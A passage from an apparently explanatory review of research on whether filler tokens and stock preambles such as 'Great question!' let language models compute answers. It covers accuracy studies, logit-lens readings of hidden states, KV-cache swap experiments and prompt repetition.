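Opus 4.6 doesn't allow prefilling, so they couldn't place "Answer:" at the end of the filler and force a number. They could only ask the model to write some filler and then answer. In about 90% of cases it wrote out its reasoning anyway. They discarded those replies, as they had to, but the ones left over were probably not a fair sample, because a model is more likely to skip the working on an easy problem. The accuracy they could measure was

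$$\frac{\sum_x P(\text{kept} \mid x)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x)}{\sum_x P(\text{kept} \mid x)}$$

where "kept" means that the model answered problem $x$ without reasoning.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of 1,000 problems are easy and half are hard, and a model answering immediately gets 95% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones right. Its true accuracy is 61.5%. Suppose also that, when asked to write filler, it answers without reasoning on 18% of the easy problems and 2% of the hard ones. Counting only those replies leaves 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, and about 88% of the answers are correct. Filler seems to raise accuracy by 27 points, even though it didn't help the model solve any of the problems.

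The printed margins give a rough estimate of how many replies survived. If each margin is one standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, then the 91.7% comes from about 80 replies and the 61.7% from about 410, out of 1,000 problems. For GPT-5.2, which also can't be prefilled, about half the arithmetic replies with filler seem to be missing, so its three-point gain is doubtful too. But on multiplication, the margins for Opus 4.6 are consistent with all 1,000 replies. Its gain there, from 65.7% to 72.8%, is much more believable and in line with the other Claude models.

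Opus 4.5 can be tested both with and without the freedom to reason, which shows roughly how large the problem is. When free to reason, it did so in 61% of replies, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When prefilling stopped it from reasoning, accuracy was 57–58%. So about ten points of the apparent gain came from selection, and the real gain was about eleven.

### Training a model to use filler

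Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B, which had gained little from filler, to benefit from it, but largely failed.

Their first method was reinforcement learning. The model wrote filler of its own choice and then an answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They applied the reward only to the answer tokens, so training did not directly favour any particular filler. The model still developed strong preferences. On multiplication, it had settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie") after about 30 training steps, and it made up lists of cities and shapes that nobody had shown it.

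These tastes brought almost no benefit. When the model could try each problem eight times, the chance of at least one correct answer was only about one point higher with its own filler than without any. A more precise test used 10,000 multiplications and a model trained with random numbers as filler:

| Condition after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 73.19% |
| Random numbers supplied | 73.62% |
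| Random numbers written by the model | 73.30% |

The larger of the two differences is 0.7 standard errors. Training made the model much better at multiplication, but it did just as well without the filler.

For their second method, imitation, Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler and answers from Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler. They varied the filler (counting or dots), the problems, and whether the model learned to reproduce the filler or only the answers. In every version, the model improved at the task, but filler gave no further improvement. They find this unsurprising because the useful work in Opus 4.5 happens in its hidden states, and the text "1 2 3" contains no trace of it to copy.

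These results are for one model, and a different training method might succeed, as pause tokens did for some of the models in the section on extra computation. But rewarding only correct answers made this model strongly favor some meaningless words over others, even though the words gave it no measurable benefit. This weakens one possible argument for the computation view, that training would not have made "Great question!" so common unless it helped the model get answers right.

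### "Let me think", repeated

Dots and numbers are very different from what a chatbot says in conversation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used a filler much closer to chatbot speech, the phrase "Let me think."

They were studying why reasoning helps models recall simple facts. A question such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" has no steps to work through, so a model has to recall the year from memory. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B all answered more of these questions correctly with reasoning on than off.

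To separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of their content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on each question with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer again. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" The table gives accuracy on a single try, in percent.

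| Test | Reasoning off | "Let me think." repeated | Real reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

The last column is only roughly comparable because it comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 and 39 of the questions. On a single try, an empty phrase seems to have produced most of the gain that real reasoning did.

The picture changes when the model gets many tries. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

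$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

A question that the model gets right in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@10 of about 42%. A high pass@$k$ therefore shows that the model can reach the answer at all, even if it rarely gives it. To sum up a whole curve in one number, they averaged the relative gain over reasoning-off, with more weight on larger $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\, g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

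Here $g_k$ is the relative gain with $k$ tries, for example 0.5 if pass@$k$ rises by half. About three-quarters of the weight is on values of $k$ above 50. By this measure, no amount of "Let me think." helped as much as real reasoning.

On SimpleQA-Verified, more repetition improved results, with small fluctuations, until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, or some 500 repetitions. Results then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) attribute the benefit to extra "computational runway" in *Thinking to recall*, a summary for Google's research blog, and stress that the returns diminish.

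Another possible reason for the gain is that Gemini may answer better in reasoning mode, whatever the reasoning contains, because it had more training in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by keeping reasoning mode on and supplying "Let me think." only once. The single phrase did consistently worse than the repeated phrase on both sets of questions. On the question about Pennington, for example, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and was still wrong after a single "Let me think.", but gave the correct year, 2018, after the long version.

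This comparison is among the best evidence for the computation view, because both conditions use the same words and differ only in how many there are. The phrase's meaning probably doesn't explain the gap, though hundreds of repetitions make a strange text that might have effects of its own. The result offers less support for a benefit from actual preambles, since they are about as long as the single phrase, which did worse than the repeated one.

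Real reasoning seems to help mostly by adding related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly with reasoning off but correctly with reasoning on, after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest in place of the full text. These facts worked considerably better than a meaningless string of similar length. On EntityQuestions, they did as well as the complete reasoning with far fewer tokens.

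### Small models and short filler

Weak models gained least in the tests so far, but Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) report the opposite in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, none of them trained to use filler, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder half of the ARC science questions. The prompts contained no solved examples. The filler consisted of spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes or padding tokens, inserted just before "Answer:". The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained 12.4 points with the best combination of filler type and length.

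The best result from so many combinations is bound to look good, so the results for a single filler, spaces, are more realistic. The table shows accuracy in percent with 0, 16 and 128 spaces.

| Model | MMLU, 0 | MMLU, 16 | MMLU, 128 | ARC, 0 | ARC, 16 | ARC, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 39.8 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.0 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
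| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.2 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. The smallest model does gain the most, but gains don't consistently shrink as models get larger. Gemma's score fell on MMLU, while Llama, which is twice its size, improved on both tests. The two Qwen models had little room to improve on ARC but more on MMLU. Very long filler sharply lowered accuracy. With 2,048 spaces, Llama fell to 32.5% on MMLU and 25.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options would score about 25%.

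The scoring may partly explain why this result differs from Greenblatt's finding that the weakest models gain nothing. Jang and colleagues didn't let the models write an answer to these questions. They compared the probabilities of the option letters after "Answer:" and took the highest. A small model can contain some information about creatine kinase and still have a bias towards a particular letter, and filler might weaken that bias without any computation on the question. This is a guess that their study doesn't test. Greenblatt's models had to produce a number, which leaves less room for such an effect.

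They also tested saved copies of the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from different points in its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks as filler lowered its ARC score. The score with filler caught up with the score without it, and slightly overtook it, only in the second half of the final pretraining stage. During post-training, filler added about one point at every checkpoint they tried. So a model can learn to benefit slightly from empty tokens through ordinary training, without the special demonstrations that the tiny transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* needed.

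The 16 spaces are the filler closest in length to a stock preamble in these studies. With them, SmolLM2's score rose 5.4 points on ARC but fell 0.8 on MMLU. The changes for the four larger models ranged from −2.5 to +1.4 points.

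## What happens inside the model at empty tokens

Accuracy scores can't show why filler helps. The extra positions may let the network work on the question, as the computation view holds. Readers of Greenblatt's post proposed a simpler explanation, that filler helps because it changes the prompt and models are sensitive to prompts. A line of dots before the answer might only cue a correct answer, much as "Okay" cues Olmo to reason.

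In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by about the same amount however the prompt described the filler. This rules out the description as the signal, but the filler itself could still be one.

The hidden states at the dots can help decide between the two explanations. If the network works on the question there, the states should contain partial results and the answer should depend on them, neither of which is necessary if the dots are only a signal.

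### Questions with a known middle step

Brauer and colleagues looked for partial results in two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four tasks whose solutions involve an intermediate value that the question doesn't state, so they knew what to look for. Each prompt began with five solved examples that contained filler, and the model had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with filler.

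| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

(Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations, so its scores in the last row aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.)

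Counting filler changed more answers than the three-point net gain on two facts suggests. Across the 1,500 questions, it turned 135 wrong answers into right ones and, judging by the reported p-value, about 80 right answers into wrong ones. The benefit isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, gained four points on letters and nothing on addition, and a reader on Redwood Research's blog reported no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on a different test set.

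Filler before the question gave no gain on these tasks. This is some evidence against the signal explanation, because the model receives the same dots in either position, although a signal right before the answer might be stronger than an earlier one. The solved examples can't fully explain the gain, because every condition had them and the gain still varied with the filler's type, length and position.

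Brauer and colleagues also let Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason, write its own filler on the equations. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. They counted only the 71% of attempts that followed the format, which could distort the comparison, but few of the rejected replies contained written reasoning.

### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

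To write a token, a model takes the hidden state from its last layer, normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the hidden state $h_i^{(k)}$ of token $i$ after some layer $k$:

$$p_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(k)})\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would favour if the network ended at that layer.

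Suppose a question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and ten dots follow it. The experimenter takes the hidden state that layer 50 outputs at the third dot, applies the formula, and ignores every token that isn't a number. If the top number is 74, the state at that dot contains tungsten's atomic number in a form that the lens can detect. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position across hundreds of pairs of elements, and counts how often the top number is the first addend, the second or their sum.

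On the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots of filler, the first addend was clearest at the start of the filler, the second addend came later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

| Value | In the example | Best position | Layer | Top number matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | 74 | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | 6 | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
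| Sum | 80 | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The last row is the least surprising, because layer 59 is close to the output and the model answered these questions correctly. The first two rows are better evidence that the model was working on the question, since neither addend is the answer. The clearest trace of the first addend was at an ordinary word, not at a dot.

When the model got the sum wrong, the addends were usually still present at the filler positions. Across all these positions pooled together, the addends were the two strongest numbers in 55.4% of wrong answers and 34.0% of right ones. The sum was among the top two in 2.0% of wrong answers and 21.7% of right ones. The model seems to have recalled the atomic numbers and then failed to add them. With capital cities, the recall itself sometimes failed, as the city's name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly.

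Attention patterns fit this account. Brauer and colleagues measured attention on the one-fact task. Without filler, DeepSeek's answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, while 13% went to the filler with ten filler tokens, or 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other. Information could therefore pass from the question through the filler to the answer, though attention weights alone don't show that the model used this route.

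### One pass, spread out

In the table's chain of equations, 50 doubles to 100, subtracting 21 gives 79, doubling gives 158, and subtracting 29 gives 129. Brauer and colleagues followed each of these values through DeepSeek V3 in 500 problems without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written working.

Without filler, the model resolved the chain at the answer position, with the earlier values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down. Unlike the written steps, the dots therefore resembled the usual single pass spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task, which doesn't prove that the two methods are different algorithms.

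The finding agrees with the theory that filler adds width but no depth, even though the task with the longest chain gained the most. That chain has four operations in a row, which should fit within DeepSeek's 61 layers, so depth may not have been the limit. The prompts also included irrelevant variables, and extra positions might help the network track which number belongs to which name.

### Swapping the filler between questions

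The logit lens shows what a hidden state contains, but the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues moved the contents of the filler from one question to another.

One pair of questions could be "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", which is 128, and "the atomic number of silicon plus 93", which is 107. The experimenters run the model on both and save the KV caches. They then replace the cached keys and values at the dots in the Mozart question with those from the dots in the silicon question. Everything else, including the words of the Mozart question, stays the same when the model answers.

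If the dots are only a signal, this swap should not change the answer, because both questions have the same dots. If the dots hold partial results, it should move the answer towards 107.

Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the swap raised the other question's answer from about 96th place among the possible next tokens to 11th. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of those where it had originally got the other question right and this one wrong. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the other answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of those cases but gave the other question's answer in only 6.4%, so the swap more often disrupted the calculation than replaced it.

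A finer version of the experiment used 50 dots and pairs of sums that shared one element. The filler covered 53 positions, including the label and similar tokens, and the logit lens had found the first addend at 12 of them.

| Positions swapped | Number of positions | Places gained by the other answer | Outright swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filler | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Where the lens finds the first addend | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
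| The rest | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

The second addend followed the same pattern, with 16 positions accounting for 85% of the effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the numbers the lens found, because a general signal to answer correctly would be unlikely to produce this result.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from these numbers. DeepSeek V3 answers 54% of the one-fact questions correctly with no filler, so it can also work out answers at other tokens. And after most of the swaps, the other question's answer still didn't rank first.

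### Recovering the numbers without an answer key

The experiments so far looked for values the researchers already knew. Brauer and colleagues also built a method that recovers the values from the hidden states alone, which should interest anyone overseeing a model.

The method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network. It subtracts each token's average probability across all the questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question. It then adds up each token's remaining score over all these layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A second language model, the judge, receives only this list and guesses what the first model was working on.

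In one printed list, the top token is the Chinese character for boron, the second is "Neptune", the fourth is "93" and the sixth is "5". The two elements were evidently neptunium and boron. (Both models often represent concepts in Chinese.)

The next table shows how often the method recovered the hidden values on questions that the model answered correctly. In the middle column, success means that the values were among the two highest-ranked tokens of the right kind. In the last column, it means that they were among the first two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

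| Task and model | No judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These are the 82–94% figures in the paper's abstract. An earlier version by Brauer and colleagues, without the equations, reported 80–95%. Given a list from a different question, the judge recovered the right values only about 1% of the time, so it wasn't relying on general knowledge of the task.

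However, the judge also uses clues other than the numbers. On problems with two facts, Brauer and colleagues replaced both addends in DeepSeek's lists with random numbers, and the judge still named the right pair in 39.2% of cases, presumably from the names of the elements. When they kept only the numbers, it did no better than the method without a judge. Finding an element's name at a dot shows that information from the question has reached that position, but it is weaker evidence of computation than finding the atomic number.

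The equations avoid this problem. Their variables have nonsense names, so the judge had no context to use and added almost nothing. The model had to calculate the value in the middle of the chain (79 in the example), and that value was among the top two numbers 82.1% of the time. The starting value, which is printed in the question, was among the top two only 2% of the time, so the model was doing more at the filler positions than copying numbers from the question.

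This method misses anything that doesn't correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary, and the tasks were chosen to have hidden values that can be expressed this way. Most of the analysis also used compressed copies of the models, though the main results for DeepSeek V3 held up at its original precision.

### When filler acts as a signal

The tests by Baherwani and colleagues give the signal explanation more support. The fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B's multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples tended to help most when it included them. Extra room for computation can't explain this pattern, because all the fillers had about the same number of tokens.

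The examples also made the choice of filler matter much less. At the two longer filler lengths, the standard deviation of the 17 fillers' effects fell from more than five points without examples to about one point with ten. The examples may teach the model to follow filler with a bare answer, which would reduce the influence of the filler's associations.

Qwen3.5-397B, whose multiplication collapsed when the filler was a list of animals, is the extreme case. Even the word "pause", which helped Opus 4.5, lowered its score by 78.9 points from a baseline of 90.6%. Filler made of one-quarter animals and three-quarters Fibonacci numbers was enough to make it write extremely long replies. This looks like a change in the kind of text the model was writing, as in the experiments on opening words, rather than a failure of arithmetic at the filler positions.

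Baherwani and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in a short piece of code, a task where every filler helped. They compared animal filler, which helped a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animals alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

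They also ran the model on Fibonacci filler and replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from animal filler. Doing this at any layer from 0 to 30 closed over 90% of the gap in accuracy. Doing it at layer 60 closed 40%, and from layer 70 onward it made accuracy slightly worse.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But the hidden states at layer 0 contain little except the words themselves, so swapping them is almost the same as changing the filler back to animals. The decline between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. A swap at layer 60 cannot change information that has already moved from the filler to other positions in lower layers, so the decline suggests that much of the useful information moves in the middle of the network. That would match the attention peak Brauer and colleagues found at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3.

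In a third test, Baherwani and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the right answer from the average hidden state over the filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70.0% of the time with animal filler and 54.7% with Fibonacci filler, compared with 56.0% in the baseline with no filler and 20% for guessing. So the animal positions contained information about the code, but they note that the model may not have used it.

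### Gains from tokens that can't see the question

The result hardest to reconcile with the computation view comes from multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending either to the question or to everything before the filler. In the second case, the hidden states at the filler can't depend on the question, so the network can't work on the question there. The table gives accuracy in percent.

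| Prompt and filler | Filler blocked from | No filler | Filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | The question | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| No examples, counting | Everything before it | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Ten examples, random numbers | The question | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Ten examples, random numbers | Everything before it | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |

Blocking the filler did not remove the gain in any row. Another run, with a higher baseline of 57.3%, gave the same result. Noise could account for much of the small gains with ten examples, but the gains without examples are five to eight points. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may help here by redistributing attention or shifting the positions of other tokens.

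Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed mechanism of this sort in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They put a string of slashes between the general instructions and the question, and let the models write their reasoning as usual. The models couldn't use the slashes to work on the question, because the slashes came before it. Even so, all six models scored higher on MATH-500, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on average over five runs.

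Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose the slashes take 10% of a token's attention in the first layer. The weights on all the other tokens then shrink to 90% of what they were, and the slashes add a small contribution of their own. If $o$ is the old output of attention and $o'$ the new one,

$$o' = \lambda o + b$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$ in this example. The slashes are identical, so they push every token in roughly the same direction, $b$. After attention, each layer passes the result through a second block, the MLP, which computes thousands of separate values called activations. Shi and colleagues found that the shift left fewer of the first layer's activations close to zero. They suspect this helps because digits and mathematical operators normally have many activations near zero, which may leave them poorly represented.

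To test the idea, they removed the slashes and directly pushed some of the near-zero activations away from zero. The table compares the two methods' results in percent.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Slashes | Shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
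| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The gains are similar, as the explanation predicts, but they are also small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Both methods have settings to tune, such as the number of slashes, and in at least one comparison Shi and colleagues report the best-performing length. Llama's baseline score on MATH-500 is 41.8%, 43.0% or 35.4% in different tables, a wider range than any of its gains. Two methods can also give similar gains for different reasons.

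The position and choice of symbol mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B only repeated the slashes and scored zero when they were at the very end of the input, where other researchers usually put filler. Replacing the slashes with question marks lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 63.6% to 58.2%.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that filler before the question didn't help DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2. A gain of one or two points would be hard to detect in tests with 637 to 1,500 questions. It is also far too small to explain DeepSeek's 30-point gain on the equations.

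### Which explanation fits which task

Neither explanation covers every result, and the right one depends on the model as well as the task.

| Task and model | Likely source of the effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, two facts and equations, DeepSeek V3 | Work on the question | Swapping the filler's contents moves the answer |
| Two facts, letters and equations, Kimi K2 | Probably work on the question | Hidden values appear where tested, and position matters |
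| Arithmetic and multiplication, Opus 4.5 | Probably work on the question | No clear gain with filler before the question |
| Counting variables, Qwen3-235B | Undecided | The information is present, but its use is unproven |
| Multiplication, Qwen3-235B | Mostly not work on the question | The gain survives when filler can't see the question |
| Multiplication with word lists, Qwen3.5-397B | A signal that changes the reply | The short answer format breaks down |
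| Written-out maths, small models | Not work on the question | The slashes come before the question |

The effect of fillers on multiplication has two different explanations, which may be because the models differ. Opus 4.5 gains about ten points with the best fillers and improves at least somewhat with nearly all of them, while Qwen3-235B gains little and its results depend on which filler is used. Perhaps Qwen can hardly use the extra positions for calculation, so most of the effect we see in it comes from side effects. Outside researchers can't check this directly because Anthropic doesn't release Opus's hidden states.

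Researchers could check this on the open models with two experiments. One is to swap the filler's contents between two multiplications, which Baherwani and colleagues did not do. The other is to block DeepSeek's filler from accessing the question, which Brauer and colleagues did not do. If the 30-point gain on the equations disappeared under that block, little of it could be due to a signal.

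## Whether results on filler apply to ordinary preambles

DeepSeek V3 can work on a question while processing a row of dots. No one has checked whether any model does the same with a stock preamble such as "Great question! I'd be happy to help." How far the result for dots applies to such preambles depends on how similar the two kinds of text are.

| | Stock preamble | Filler in experiments |
|---|---|---|
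| Length | About 5–20 tokens | Mostly 25–300 tokens |
| Position | Between question and answer | Between question and answer |
| Content | Varied words with a meaning | One fixed, usually regular sequence |
| Setting | Ordinary reply, often after reasoning | Immediate answer, usually after solved examples |

### What ten tokens could add

The published gains from filler grow fastest at short lengths, so the shortness of ordinary preambles may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The shortest filler in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* was a count to 30, or about 60 tokens. The table compares the gain from that count with the largest gain at any length, in percentage points.

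| Model | Competition, count to 30 | Competition, best length | Arithmetic, count to 30 | Arithmetic, best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

In every case, the first 60 or so tokens brought more than half of the largest gain. This puts rough limits on what ten tokens would do. Let $g(n)$ be the gain from $n$ tokens. If each token adds something, but no more than the token before it, then

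$$\tfrac{10}{60}\, g(60) \;\le\; g(10) \;\le\; g(60)$$

For Opus 4.5, that gives between 0.6 and 3.8 points on the competition problems and between 1.6 and 9.7 on arithmetic.

Results from the open models suggest that the upper part of such a range is possible. Brauer and colleagues tested models with filler of only ten dots and counted their right and wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

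| Task and model | No filler | Ten dots | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 70 | 72 |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 | 70 |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 69 | 77 | 75 |

The middle column comes from separate runs on somewhat different sets of questions, so ten dots can appear to beat the best result. In one of those runs, DeepSeek scored 22.4% on two-fact questions without any filler, so its real gain there may be nearer two points than three. Even so, ten dots seem to bring most of the benefit. A count from 1 to 5, which is also about as long as a polite opening, did at least as well on one-fact questions, with 361 correct answers to the dots' 350. Swapping the filler's contents between questions also affected the answer at every length from 10 to 100,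 though the effect grew with length.

So a stock preamble is probably long enough to matter, at least for models and tasks like these.

### The other words before the answer

Preambles and filler are most alike in their position, since both come after the question. A chatbot also writes its own preamble, and Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 gained from filler they wrote themselves.

But an ordinary reply has other words before the answer. In "Great question! The school has 1,251 students", the phrase "The school has" also gives the model a few positions to work on the number. An immediate-answer test removes nearly all such words. If each extra token helps less than the one before, as the curves suggest, a ten-token preamble adds less to a full sentence than it would to a bare number.

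The content of filler and preambles is harder to compare because researchers have rarely used natural prose as filler. Baherwani and colleagues list natural prose among the things they did not test. Their closest substitute was "lorem ipsum", and its effect varied widely between models. It helped Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did, but it cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to under 1%, while dots raised that score slightly.

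Training can also change which filler works. Lorem ipsum raised Qwen3-235B's score by 3.5 points before reinforcement learning on multiplication, but lowered it by 1.6 points afterwards. Chatbots have been trained on many replies that open with a courtesy, so these openings seem unlikely to cause a collapse like that of Qwen3.5-397B.

Brauer and colleagues concluded that filler mainly has to avoid being disruptive, since scrambled sequences did about ten points worse than regular ones. A phrase the model chose itself shouldn't be disruptive. Ordinary words can evidently hold partial results too, because the clearest trace of the first number in their sums was at the label "Filler:". But in the one test that used chatbot speech as filler, a single "Let me think." did worse than hundreds of repetitions of it.

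### Ordinary replies are a different setting

The setting is probably the most important difference. Most gains from filler came after solved examples, which ordinary chats lack, and Kimi K2.5 still needed the examples when it wrote the filler itself. (Post-training may do a similar job, since it supplies many replies in which a courtesy comes before an answer, but this is a guess.)

Ordinary replies can also include written reasoning, which leaves hidden steps much less to add.

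One informal observation would fit the computation view. A reader of Greenblatt's post noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a short message before using a tool much more often when its reasoning is off, and wondered whether the model uses these messages to gain time for hidden computation. A simpler explanation is that with reasoning on, the model can put the same remarks in its reasoning and has less need to repeat them in the reply. The messages also tend to name the next step, which makes them partly written planning and not just filler. Cavaglione's coding test removed most such lines and found no clear harm.

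### Preambles that restate the question

Some openings restate the user's question, for example "You want to know the size of a school where 834 students, or two-thirds, take music." This isn't a stock preamble as defined here, because it fits only one question. Unlike "Great question!", it repeats the facts of the problem, which could help the model.

A second reading is useful because a token can't attend to later ones. When a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ appears twice, the second copy of $x_i$ can draw on

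$$x_1, \dots, x_n, \; x_1, \dots, x_i$$

so every token in the second copy has access to the complete question.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) designed a task called NameIndex to show the effect. The prompt is a list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" The model processes the first copy of the list before the question, without information about which name will matter. When the prompt is repeated, the question also comes before the second copy of the list, so the model can use it to identify the 25th name while processing that copy. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%.

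That task was designed to exaggerate the benefit, but the effect also appeared on standard tests. Leviathan and colleagues asked seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to answer without reasoning, and compared results across 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 combinations and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold was lenient, at $p < 0.1$, but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

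They also replaced the second copy with an equal length of full stops, and the gain disappeared. For these models, the gain therefore came from the repeated content. This test is very close to putting dots in place of a preamble that restates the question, except that the repetition was in the user's prompt.

Multiple-choice tests also support this explanation. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, because the model had first processed the options without access to the question. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) similarly reports that when the options came before a passage, repeating them after it raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. In prompts where the passage came first, blocking the options' attention to it cut accuracy by 26.8%.

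The same seems to hold for images. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), models that read both text and images performed better with a second copy of an image, and they improved just as much when its pieces were in random order. The benefit came from processing the whole image again, regardless of the order.

### Repetition compared with filler

Greenblatt tested both repetition and filler on the same problems, which helps separate the benefit of the added text's content from the benefit of its length. The table shows changes in percentage points. The repetition columns use five copies of each competition problem and ten of each arithmetic problem.

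| Model | Competition, repeated | Competition, filler | Arithmetic, repeated | Arithmetic, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +13.0 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +5.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 | +8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.6 | +7.2 | +15.1 | −21.4 |
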